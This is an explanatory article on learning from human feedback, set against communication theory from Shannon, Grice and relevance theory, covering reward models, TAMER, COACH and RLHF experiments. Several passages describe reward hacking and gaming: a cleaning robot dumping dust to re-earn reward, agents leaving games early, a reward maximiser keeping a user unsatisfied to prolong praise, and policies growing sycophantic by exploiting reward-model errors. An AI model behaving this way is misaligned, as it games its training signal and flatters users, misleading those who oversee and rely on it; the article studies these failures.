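# Human feedback in reinforcement learning as communication, compared with social interaction

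## What human feedback is, and what the comparison with social interaction claims

In machine learning, human feedback is anything a person does or says that an artificial agent can use to learn how it should behave. People score a performance, pick the better of two, correct a movement, demonstrate a task or explain a rule. Developers have trained robots and game-playing programs this way and, most visibly, the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The idea is much older. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed giving a machine good sense organs and then teaching it like a child, by pointing things out and naming them. In 1959, John McCarthy described an "advice taker", a program that would draw conclusions from whatever statements people gave it. *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Liu, 2023) traces today's methods to both.

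The teacher is the person who gives feedback, whatever the purpose, and the agent is the system that acts and learns. Researchers often explain the interaction between teacher and agent by comparing it with ordinary social interaction. To judge that comparison, we first need to know what happens in the agent when the teacher presses a button to give feedback.

### How an agent learns from reward

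In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called reward. For a robot cleaning a living room, the state at each moment consists of where it stands, what it holds and what its camera shows. The robot chooses an action, such as wiping or moving to the shelf, which leads with some probability to a new state and yields a reward. The rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state is its policy. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as it can over the whole run, which may mean giving up reward now for more later.

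How much "later" counts depends on the discount factor, written γ, a number from 0 to 1. The agent multiplies a reward that lies *h* steps ahead by γ to the power *h*, and adds up the results. The sum is the return. For a run τ of *H* steps, with states *s* and actions *a*, it is

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and about 3.5 ten steps later. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. Outcomes are partly random, so the agent aims for the highest average return.

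### Why the reward is hard to write down

In a board game, the designer can give a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The right reward is much less clear for a household robot or a car in city traffic, two examples from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023). If the designer rewards only a clean room, an untrained robot almost never gets a signal to learn from, because it almost never cleans the whole room. The designer therefore adds smaller rewards for things that usually accompany success, such as each gram of dust in the bin. The robot can then earn more by tipping the bin out on the carpet and sweeping the dust up again.

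Researchers call this reward hacking, and it also happens outside invented examples. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that kept collecting intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that left a game early to escape penalties. In each case the agent pursued the reward as specified, but the designer had specified something that only tends to accompany what they wanted.

A person could in principle assign the numerical rewards instead, and some early systems worked that way. Kaufmann and colleagues give three reasons why this is usually impractical: it takes a great deal of human effort, the agent has to wait for each score before it can continue learning, and people find it hard to score single actions consistently.

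### Learning the reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the usual way round these difficulties. In its most common form it has three steps.

1. Collect comparisons. The system shows a teacher two stretches of behaviour, such as two clips of the robot or two answers from a language model, and the teacher picks the better one. Human attention is expensive, so the system may choose the pairs about which it is most uncertain.
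2. Fit a reward model. This is a separate model, usually a neural network, that learns to put numbers on behaviour so that the option the teacher picked tends to get the higher total. The usual formula treats the teacher's choice as a matter of probability, which leaves room for mistakes.
3. Train the policy against the reward model. From here on it is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the model's estimate in the place of the reward that nobody could write down.

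The steps can repeat, with new behaviour supplying new pairs. (Some newer methods for language models skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons.)

The teacher doesn't have to be present while the agent learns. The teacher's choices go into a dataset, the reward model learns from the dataset, and the policy learns from the reward model. For a language model, the teachers are typically paid annotators who judge outputs and never meet the eventual users. Kaufmann and colleagues note that many studies of new algorithms have no teacher, because the researchers simulate the feedback.

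### The comparison

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) open *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* with this comparison. They write that, "similar to how humans interact in social contexts", people can use many kinds of feedback to convey their preferences, intentions and knowledge to an agent. They then object that applications are often narrow and disregard human factors, meaning the abilities, limits, motives and circumstances of the people who give the feedback.

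The comparison involves two claims, which need different kinds of support. The first is that people can communicate with a machine in many ways, as they can with each other. Hardly anyone would dispute that, although practice is less varied. Metz and colleagues observe that choices between two options have become so common that "RLHF" is often used as a synonym for learning from preferences. The second claim is that feedback serves the same kind of function between a person and a machine as talk and gesture do between people. This is far stronger, and the phrase "similar to" leaves unclear how much of it a writer means to assert. Liu comes closer to asserting it, writing that an agent with a human teacher learns in a similar fashion to a person learning from somebody else's expertise. Neither paper is mainly about the comparison. Metz and colleagues classify feedback along nine dimensions,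 and Liu weighs the effects of RLHF on society.

Human feedback can convey preferences, intentions or knowledge, which are easy to confuse. Metz and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has just cleaned a wooden table. Its owner might say that she did not like how it did that. She might tell it to clean the table again with a different cleaner. Or she might explain that wooden surfaces of this type always need a special cleaner. They call these remarks evaluative, instructive and descriptive, respectively. Roughly, the remarks convey what she likes, what she wants done now, and what she knows.

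The match is loose, since telling the robot to use another cleaner also shows that she disliked the result and probably knows something about cleaners. But a sensible learner should treat each of these contents differently. Her dislike is relevant to future jobs for her, but perhaps not to jobs for the neighbours. The instruction no longer applies once the robot has carried it out. Her information about wood applies to every such table, whatever its owner's preferences, and unlike her dislike or her instruction, it can be false.

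If she teaches by comparison alone, she watches two clips, one with the ordinary cleaner and one with the special one, and picks the second. She may hate the smell of the ordinary cleaner, want the table to shine tonight because guests are coming, or know that the ordinary cleaner strips the varnish, but the label is the same in all three cases. With enough clips, the reward model may learn that the choice of cleaner matters, but the labels don't include her reason, which determines which cleaner to use on a painted shelf. According to *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), standard methods still don't directly use the teacher's stated reasons when learning the reward.

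Richer feedback helps, though perhaps less than one would hope, because the system then simplifies it. In the formal scheme of Metz and colleagues, most feedback becomes a target (a set of behaviours) paired with a number.

| The owner's remark | Content | What gets the number |
|---|---|---|
| She did not like how the robot cleaned the table | Preference | The behaviour she watched |
| Use a different cleaner | Intention | The action she asked for, often with the top value |
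| This type of wood always needs a special cleaner | Knowledge | A feature, wherever it turns up |

So the agent learns a fact about varnish as a preference for a certain bottle near wood. If the manufacturer changed the varnish, a person who knew the fact could work out that the rule no longer held, but an agent that had only the number could not. Metz and colleagues also allow for a record of the context in which the feedback arose, but the policy still learns from the reward.

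### Two accounts of communication

Whether any of this deserves the name of communication depends on what communication is, and there are two well-known answers.

The standard illustration of the code account is *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), which addresses how to reproduce at one point a message selected at another. A source produces the message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, the signal crosses a channel where noise may corrupt it, and a receiver turns it back into a message for its destination. Shannon calls meaning "irrelevant to the engineering problem" and treats the message as one selected from a set of possible messages. When all are equally likely, the logarithm of their number measures the information. A choice between two clips therefore carries at most one bit, and a full ranking of five clips, which has 120 possible orders, carries at most about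 6.9 bits. This measure does not depend on the teacher's expertise.

According to the code account of how people understand each other, a speaker encodes a message and the hearer decodes it with an identical copy of the code. Wilson and Sperber (2004) describe the account this way in *Relevance Theory*, but reject it in favour of an inferential account, in which the speaker provides evidence of what she intends to convey and the hearer infers it from that evidence. The hearer still decodes the speaker's words, but what he decodes is only part of the evidence.

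The inferential account goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. His paper *Meaning* (1957) begins with two uses of the word "mean". Spots can mean measles without anyone meaning anything by them, but only if the patient actually has measles. When a bus conductor rings the bell three times to signal that the bus is full, he means that it is full even if he is mistaken and there is still room.

According to Grice, a person means something by an act if they intend it to produce an effect in an audience by means of the audience's recognition of that intention. To show why intending an effect is not enough, he describes a host who wants a greedy visitor to leave the room. If the host throws a pound note out of the window and the visitor runs after it, the host has told him nothing, because he relied on the visitor's greed and it made no difference whether the visitor saw through him. If the host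 points to the door instead, he relies on the visitor to understand that the host wants him to leave.

Grice adds that recognising the speaker's intention must give the audience a reason to respond. He imagines someone whose nature makes him blush whenever he recognises that a certain grunt is meant to make him blush. Grice denies that the grunt would mean anything, because the recognition would cause the blush without giving him a reason for it.

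Wilson and Sperber give an everyday example. If a guest leaves her empty glass where the host will see it, he may conclude that she might like another drink. If she waves the glass at him, he may conclude that she *would* like one, because she openly wants him to draw that conclusion. Background knowledge supplies much of the rest of the meaning. In Grice's example, when a man at a fire calls for a "pump", nobody brings him a bicycle pump.

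Both the inferential account and the code account can involve inference. Bryant (2015), in *Inferential communication and information theory*, objected that the code model was a straw man, because information theory does not specify how a signal relates to its content and decoding can involve any amount of inference. In the discussion that followed, Olivier Morin agreed about decoding and suggested that the one real difference was mindreading, the ability to work out what is in another person's mind. Dan Sperber narrowed the difference further, replying that the audience's inference is distinctive because it concerns the communicator's intention to inform and her intention to make that intention known.

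Fitting a reward model in RLHF is inference, but that alone does not show that the machine is doing what Grice described. The usual reward model treats the teacher's choices roughly as a doctor treats spots, as signs of an underlying condition. The calculation does not include whether the teacher wanted anyone to conclude anything from them.

The two accounts also explain why the field's terms imply different views of feedback. For Shannon a channel is "merely the medium used to transmit the signal". The term "feedback channel" therefore assumes that the teacher has the complete message in her head before she presses anything. The remaining problems are capacity and noise, and the remedy is more or better channels. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), for example, turns to implicit channels on the grounds that button presses and comparisons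 tire people and interrupt the interaction. "Social interaction" suggests two parties who each take account of what the other is likely to think. On this view, more capacity helps little if the learner never considers why the teacher chose one signal over another.

Metz and colleagues open their paper by comparing feedback to social interaction, and a few pages later describe it as something a human transmits and an algorithm translates into reward. They note that for a button or a slider, the translation may pass the value on unchanged. But they also want the translation to take account of the teacher's state and situation, so they don't treat feedback as simply a code.

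### Four views of what a press of the button is

Research on human feedback contains at least four views of what feedback is. On the reward view, feedback is a quantity that the agent should learn to maximize. On the evidence view, the teacher has preferences that the agent cannot see, and each choice the teacher makes is fallible evidence of them. On the message view, the teacher chooses a signal to lead the agent to a particular conclusion, and the agent has to work out which one. On the context view, a signal's meaning depends on who gave it, what they knew, how tired they were and what the interface allowed them to express.

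A designer can use more than one of these views in the same system, perhaps one for buttons and another for speech. But the views differ on particular cases. Suppose the owner presses "good" when the robot is halfway through wiping the table, after a wipe that was poor but better than yesterday's. If the press is a reward, it adds to the robot's total, and a policy that prolonged the job to earn more presses would count as a success, because total reward is the only standard. If it is evidence, the owner either likes wipes of that quality or has made an error. If it is a message, it may well mean "keep going that way", which would be neither an error nor a sign that the owner likes poor wiping. On the context view, one would also want to know whether the app had a button for "better, but not yet good".

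They also differ on whether the agent needs a model of the teacher's mind, whether the same press from the owner's son should count the same, and how to interpret silence. A silent teacher gives nothing to learn from, either to an agent that only adds up rewards or to a method that learns from choices. Between people, however, Wilson and Sperber note that someone who pointedly fails to answer a question can communicate that she is unable or unwilling to answer. Metz and colleagues allow that a teacher's silence may count as agreement, but she may also have left the room.

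## The view that feedback is a reward to be maximised

The reward view comes from the study of animals. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike watched cats learn to escape from boxes. He concluded that an animal becomes more likely to repeat an act in a given situation if the act brought satisfaction, and less likely if it brought discomfort. He called this the law of effect. B. F. Skinner later built on the same idea in his account of operant conditioning, in which an experimenter can shape what an animal does by controlling which acts lead to food or a shock. A rat can learn to press a lever for food without any idea of what the experimenter wants.

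If praise is pleasant and scolding unpleasant, a child could learn from them through the same mechanism as from honey and bee stings. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue against this view in *Social is special*, but they also set out the case for it. Rewards and punishments change the behaviour of animals from sea slugs to chimpanzees, and brain imaging suggests that people process material rewards and facial expressions in similar regions.

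Treating feedback as a reward appeals to designers because the agent needs no theory of the teacher's mind. The designer connects the teacher's button to the reward input of an ordinary reinforcement learner. The agent can't misjudge the teacher's intentions, because it never estimates them. Animal training shows that such simple signals can teach complex behaviour. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites animals that guide blind people, locate mines at sea and detect cancer.

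The view has done less well as an account of how people teach each other. According to Ho and colleagues, psychologists in the 1950s and 1960s tried to explain child-rearing through operant conditioning. They had some success, for instance in reinforcing altruism, but the field eventually moved on to observation and instruction. One difficulty is that people can keep up a behaviour after the reward stops. Ho and colleagues imagine a student who writes short, clear sentences because his mentor praises them, and who still does so after he graduates and the mentor no longer reads his work. If he had written that way only for the praise, he should have dropped the habit once the praise ended.

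### Cobot

Cobot was an early attempt to let a whole community train an agent by reward. It was a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users moved between the rooms of a mansion, talked, and typed verbs such as "hug" to act on one another. Cobot was already popular there for answering questions about who talked to whom when Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let it act on its own initiative in May 2000, as they describe in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2000). Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, start a topic in one of four ways, comment on the mood in the room, introduce two users to each other, or start one of two versions of a "roll call", a local word game in which users declare one after another that they share a sentiment, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky.

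Any user could reward or punish Cobot, and the learning algorithm credited the resulting number to Cobot's latest action. Hugs and spanks also counted, but for less. Since people wanted different things, Isbell and colleagues had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user and mix the policies of the users in the room. This also kept the most active trainers from determining how Cobot behaved with everyone else.

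Over five months Cobot took 63,123 actions of this kind and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Most users lost interest quickly (218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer), and for most users the learned policy stayed close to choosing at random. But "User M", who gave feedback 594 times, liked roll calls, and Cobot learned to choose them for M with probability 0.99. "User S", who gave 69 rewards and punishments, preferred comments on the mood in the room, and their probability rose to 0.38 from the chance level of 0.11. When M or S came in, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards what they liked.

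By the usual measure, though, Cobot was getting worse, because its average reward fell. Isbell and colleagues attribute the fall to users tiring of things that had amused them at first and to satisfied users no longer giving feedback. M and S both gave less feedback over time, although Cobot had learned their tastes.

Satisfied users' silence is a problem for the view that more reward means more success. M gradually stopped rewarding Cobot as its behaviour came closer to what M wanted. A more capable reward maximiser would have had a reason to keep M slightly unsatisfied, if that kept M praising it. Ho and colleagues cite Cobot when they call the results of training machines by reward "spectacularly disappointing", which seems too harsh. Cobot did learn from the few people who taught it steadily, but average reward was a bad measure of that learning.

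### The positive reward cycle

A worse problem can arise even when the teacher is attentive and responds sensibly to every step. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), describe an owner who wants her dog Fido to walk along a path into the house. She gives him a biscuit for each step in the right direction. If Fido only wants biscuits, he will keep walking back to earn them again. They call this a positive reward cycle, meaning a sequence of steps that returns to its starting point with a net gain in reward.

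Suppose that Fido is standing next to the door. Entering earns +1 and ends the task. Stepping back earns −0.5, and stepping forward again earns +1. The owner has done nothing strange, since she praises every right step and scolds every wrong one. But with discount factor γ, going back and forth for ever is worth

$$-0.5 + \gamma - 0.5\gamma^2 + \gamma^3 - \dots = \frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1-\gamma^2}$$

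| Discount factor γ | Value of cycling for ever | Value of entering now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 1 |

The two values are equal when γ² + γ = 1.5, so γ is about 0.82. If γ is higher, a dog that maximises reward never goes in.

The owner can repair this. At γ = 0.9, she could make the scolding for a backward step larger than 0.71, or make entering worth more than 2.1. But the right amounts depend on γ, which she can't see, and at γ = 0.99 she would have to make entering worth about 25. She would have to design an incentive scheme instead of commenting on each step. People don't seem to do this by default. Ho found in *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback* that most people who trained virtual dogs gave feedback that contained such a cycle.

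### TAMER: acting on the immediate prediction

One solution is to make the agent short-sighted, as Knox and Stone (2008) did in *TAMER* ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). Their agent learns to predict the number that the teacher would give for each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't count future feedback when choosing, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone's reason is that an attentive teacher has already considered an action's long-term consequences when she judges it. Fido now compares +1 for entering with −0.5 for stepping back, and goes in.

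The agent adjusts the model in proportion to the difference between the feedback it receives and the feedback it predicted. If the teacher gives no feedback, the agent leaves the model unchanged, because the teacher may have looked away or may be satisfied. Silence, which lowered Cobot's average reward, therefore does not affect this model.

Delay is harder to deal with. People take time to react, and a fast agent may act several times before the teacher presses anything. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assume that each press concerns one recent action, but that the agent doesn't know which. They choose a probability density *f* for the teacher's reaction time. An action that began *t*ᵢ seconds before the press and ended *t*ᵢ₋₁ seconds before it then receives credit equal to the probability that the teacher meant it:

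$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

They used this in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed reaction times were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because the press came too soon to be a reaction to it. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The agent then predicts the feedback for this weighted mixture of actions and uses the error to correct its model.

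In the 2008 experiment, nine people, four of whom had no background in computer science, trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines a game on average. Of the methods without a teacher that Knox and Stone used for comparison, one needed 120 games to reach 50 lines, and others had learned nothing by game 100. The best of these methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than TAMER ever did. Knox and Stone suspected that TAMER was limited by the way it updated its model rather than by the teaching. In Mountain Car, with 19 trainers, TAMER was ahead for the first five episodes, after which a well-tuned learner without a teacher performed about as well.

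Whether TAMER still belongs to the reward view depends partly on how that view is defined. The agent seeks approval and does not model why the teacher approves. But as Ho points out, when the discount factor is low enough, an agent that maximises reward behaves like one that treats each signal as a judgement of the action. TAMER avoids the cycle by working in this range, where the two readings lead to the same behaviour. The teacher then has to do all the looking ahead. If the owner rewards Fido only for entering the house, Fido learns nothing about which way to walk from the far end of the path.

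### Generous teachers and patient agents

An agent that could plan ahead from human reward would leave the teacher with less to do, so Knox and Stone then investigated how much weight it could give to the future. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), they identified what they call a "positive circuits" problem, which arises at high discount factors in tasks that end at a goal. They traced it to people's bias towards giving positive reward.

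A teacher with this bias can cause the problem without favouring any particular loop. Suppose her feedback averages +0.2 a step, whatever the agent does. Never finishing is then worth 0.2/(1 − γ), which is 0.4 at γ = 0.5, 2 at γ = 0.9 and 20 at γ = 0.99. The agent does best to avoid the goal unless reaching it is worth more than that.

Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, found that the positivity of human reward also caused problems in one of their set-ups where the task never ends, even though there is no goal to cut off the praise. MacGlashan and colleagues add that planning on the learned reward requires a model of the environment and special treatment of the points where a task ends.

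*Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (Knox and Stone, 2015) drew on both earlier papers. Its six experiments examine how positive the teacher's rewards are, how strongly the agent discounts later rewards, whether the task has an end, and how these affect performance. A designer normally chooses the discount factor to fit the task, but with a human teacher it also has to fit how the teacher tends to give praise.

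### COACH: feedback relative to the current policy

Both a reward maximiser and TAMER work best if the same action in the same state always gets the same feedback. Knox and Stone suspected that feedback changes over time, because teachers raise their standards as the agent improves, so they chose a kind of model that could adapt as the feedback changed. MacGlashan and colleagues later tested this suspicion directly.

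People recruited online trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided the green squares. They learned beforehand whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. After each step they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (treats). In the first two rounds, the bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog took a detour, and the good dog took the best route. In the third round every dog took the detour, so that all three groups were judging the same first step.

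| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers of a bad dog praised the step, while the other trainers punished it. To model this, MacGlashan and colleagues use the advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. Here *Q* is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its current policy π, and *V* is the return it can expect if it follows π from *s* onward. The advantage measures how much better the action is than what the agent usually does.

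Suppose a bad move is worth 1, a passable one 5 and the best one 10, and a teacher scores each move relative to the one the dog usually makes. If the dog nearly always makes the bad move, the passable one earns +4. Once the dog nearly always makes the best move, the passable one earns −5 and the best one earns 0. This would explain why Cobot's satisfied users stopped giving feedback.

The experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. In the third round the alright dog did what it had done before, so its advantage was zero. Its trainers still punished it, on average slightly more than the good dog's trainers punished theirs, although the good dog's performance had got worse. The difference was not significant. The alright dog's trainers probably compared its behaviour with the target as well as with its earlier behaviour.

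The learning algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this is COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". It has no reward model and no estimate of future reward. After each action, it changes the policy's parameters θ by

$$\alpha f \cdot \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi$ is the direction of change that makes the action just taken more likely. The feedback *f* determines whether the policy moves in that direction or the opposite one, and how far, scaled by the learning rate α. Dividing by the action's probability compensates for the agent taking likely actions more often and so having more chances to learn from them. If the teacher gives no feedback, *f* is zero and the policy doesn't change. If the teacher's feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.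 In practice, the teacher can only estimate the agent's policy by watching it.

For use on a robot, they added a fixed delay of about 0.2 seconds and "eligibility traces", fading records of recent actions that let one press affect several of them. One author trained a small wheeled robot, which made a decision every 33 milliseconds, to perform five behaviours with a ball and a cylinder. Training each behaviour took less than two minutes. To teach the robot to go to the cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave a large reward, which the traces applied to the whole approach.

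TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviours and tended to forget. In one test, the trainer had taught the TAMER robot to stay still near the ball by giving many quick rewards. When the trainer later rewarded it once more for staying, the robot moved away, because TAMER treated the single reward as a new, lower estimate of the value of staying. With COACH, any reward for an action strengthens that action. The failure is informative, but the robot study had a single trainer, who knew the algorithm and chose training strategies that suited it.

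The traces also bring back part of the earlier problem. Summed over a run, they credit each action with all the feedback that follows it, reduced by a constant factor for each step of delay. This is the same kind of sum that kept Fido out of the house, so a slowly fading trace can reinforce a step back because the next step forward earns praise.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that learned from raw images in the game Minecraft. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues analysed COACH under three kinds of feedback a person might give, including the advantage, and found that it can behave sub-optimally under each. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges under all three. They wanted an agent to respond well to a teacher before the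 two have had much practice together, when it can't know which kind of feedback she gives.

### Policy training in current language models

In TAMER, COACH and related work, a person trained an agent live with a button or a slider. In standard RLHF, the policy trains against a reward model instead, and this step still treats feedback almost entirely as a reward to be maximised. Nothing in this step represents the annotator or her reasons.

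A reward model also supplies the steady feedback that Cobot lacked. Isbell and colleagues contrasted their users with the "automated and indefatigable reward source" of typical reinforcement learning, and a reward model is such a source. It keeps scoring outputs when people might get bored, or stop responding because the policy already performs well. But Isbell and colleagues could learn something about their users from boredom and silence, whereas a fixed reward model keeps giving high scores to whatever the annotators once preferred.

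If the reward model scores each complete answer once, the policy receives no intermediate rewards, so Fido's cycle doesn't arise. The cycle could return when a language model is rewarded for progress during a long task.

COACH relied on the teacher to judge each action against the agent's usual behaviour. In an actor-critic algorithm, a software component called the critic instead estimates how well the current policy will do on average, and the algorithm compares each result with that estimate. If a developer trains a language model this way, the annotator only has to decide which of two answers is better and doesn't need to know how well the model usually performs.

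Maximising the reward is still risky because the policy can raise its score wherever the reward model is wrong. If annotators favoured flattering answers, for example, training will make the policy more sycophantic. Interpreting the annotators' choices and allowing for their mistakes has to happen earlier, in the reward model, which treats each choice as evidence of what they prefer.

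## The view that feedback is evidence of hidden preferences

Most RLHF rests on the evidence view. Researchers represent the teacher's preferences as a hidden reward function and treat each piece of feedback as a noisy measurement of it. The agent uses approval to estimate what the teacher values and acts on that estimate, rather than trying to collect approval. When the owner of the cleaning robot picks one clip over another, the robot gains evidence that she values what the chosen clip shows, but it gains no reward.

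Measurements can be wrong, so the agent also needs an assumption about how people make mistakes.

### The noisy-rational choice model

The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often, and that they make fewer mistakes when the options are further apart. The standard formula for two options comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things through paired comparisons. If the teacher values clip 1 at $R_1$ and clip 2 at $R_2$, she picks clip 1 with probability

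$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

If the values are equal, she picks each clip half the time. She picks the better clip 73% of the time when the values differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 95% when they differ by 3. Only the difference matters, so values of 100 and 101 give the same 73% as values of 0 and 1. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

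The more general version, the noisy-rational or Boltzmann model, multiplies every value by a number β that represents how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at high β she almost always picks the best option. For two clips whose values differ by 1, raising β from 1 to 3 raises her chance of picking the better one from 73% to 95%, just as tripling the difference in value would. The agent therefore can't tell from her choices alone whether she cares a lot or chooses carefully. Using one β for everybody also ignores differences between people and situations, so some researchers call for personal, contextual and dynamic models.

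The designer fits a reward model by looking for the values that make the teacher's actual choices most probable. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to her choice. If the model assigned 73% to one clip, the loss is 0.31 if she picked that clip and 1.31 if she picked the other. A model that assigns 50% to every option has a loss of 0.69, so a useful model must have a lower loss than that.

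A teacher's mistakes can even help the agent. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe a choice between a safe action that yields 0 and a risky one that has equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. The risk is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a teacher who never makes mistakes ranks winning above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above losing, so her comparisons don't reveal which action is better. If a teacher makes mistakes more often when two outcomes are close in value, the frequency of her mistakes also reveals how far apart they are.

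### The 2017 experiments

Researchers had learned rewards from comparisons before, but mostly on small problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the method to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of a task and showed them pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractors could pick a clip, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them, and they usually answered within five seconds. The team trained the reward model and the policy at the same time.

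Christiano and colleagues made one change to the formula, which was to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people occasionally slip even when the choice is obvious. This lowers the probability for a difference of 3 from 95% to about 91%, and the probability never exceeds 95%, however large the difference.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
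| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but often below training on the true reward |
| Backflips by a simulated hopping robot | 900 | Repeated backflips with upright landings, after less than an hour of feedback |

The backflip was the most important result because nobody had a reward function for it. The method was also cheap. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. The evidence is limited, though, because they ran each task only once with human feedback, and they gave the feedback themselves for the backflip and two of the eight robot tasks.

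The agent also needed fresh comparisons throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score, and kept up extremely long rallies. The comparisons had covered an untrained agent's clumsy play, so the reward model had little information about the play that came later.

In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the game's own score with the same kind of learning algorithm. The player has to overtake other cars, which an agent rarely manages by chance, and the contractors who gave the feedback tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a helpful side effect, but their formula assumes that people compare the reward collected within each clip. A car that is only catching up hasn't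 overtaken anyone yet, so the contractors seem to have judged where the clip was heading.

### Other kinds of feedback as choices

A comparison is obviously a choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that many other kinds of feedback are choices too, even if nobody presents the person with a list of options. To interpret any of them, the designer has to specify two things: the set of options *C* that the person could have chosen from, and a "grounding" ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour. The probability that the person chooses option *c* is then proportional to the exponential of its value:

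$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

With two clips and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. Other kinds of feedback need different options and groundings.

| What the teacher does | Options she could have chosen from | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips | The two clips | The behaviour in the clip |
| Demonstrates a task | Every path she could have shown | The path itself |
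| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push she could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Standing still from now on, or carrying on as planned |

An agent can infer a good deal about a person's preferences from a single act, such as switching it off. Suppose a robot is about to push a vase off a shelf, and it assigns equal probability to its owner treasuring the vase and wanting to get rid of it. If she treasures the vase, carrying on is worth −3 and stopping is worth 0, so with β = 1 she would switch the robot off with probability 95%. If she wants to get rid of it, carrying on is worth +1, and she would switch the robot off with probability 27%. If she does switch it off, the probability that she treasures the vase rises from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.27), or about 78%. The robot should therefore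 stop, and also be more careful with the vase in future.

Jeon and colleagues apply the same approach to praise and punishment. They suggest that praise stands for what the robot did, and punishment for what the person had expected it to do. On this reading, the teacher compares the robot's behaviour with her expectation, which fits the online dog trainers who praised a bad dog for a step that they punished in a better one. People also reveal preferences without trying to teach anything. If the shoes at the front door are in a neat row, someone must have taken the trouble to arrange them.

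Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for using the exponential formula. Suppose we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. Many patterns of choice would fit, and the noisy-rational model is the one with the highest entropy, meaning it adds no further assumptions about which mistakes she makes. This makes it a sensible default when we know nothing else, but it isn't evidence that people's mistakes follow that pattern.

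### How much information a choice can carry

The number of options limits how much the agent can learn from one choice. By Shannon's measure, a comparison of two items carries at most 1 bit. A full ranking of four items has 24 possible orders and carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, so an agent would need at least five comparisons to learn as much. A demonstration of ten moves, each in one of four directions, has about a million possible versions and carries at most 20 bits.

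The teacher's mistakes reduce these amounts. If both answers to a comparison are equally likely beforehand and the teacher is right 95% of the time, her answer gives the agent about 0.71 bits of information about which clip is better. If she is right 73% of the time, it gives only 0.16 bits. Comparing nearly equal clips is therefore a poor use of the teacher's time, because she finds the comparisons hard and her answers give the agent little information.

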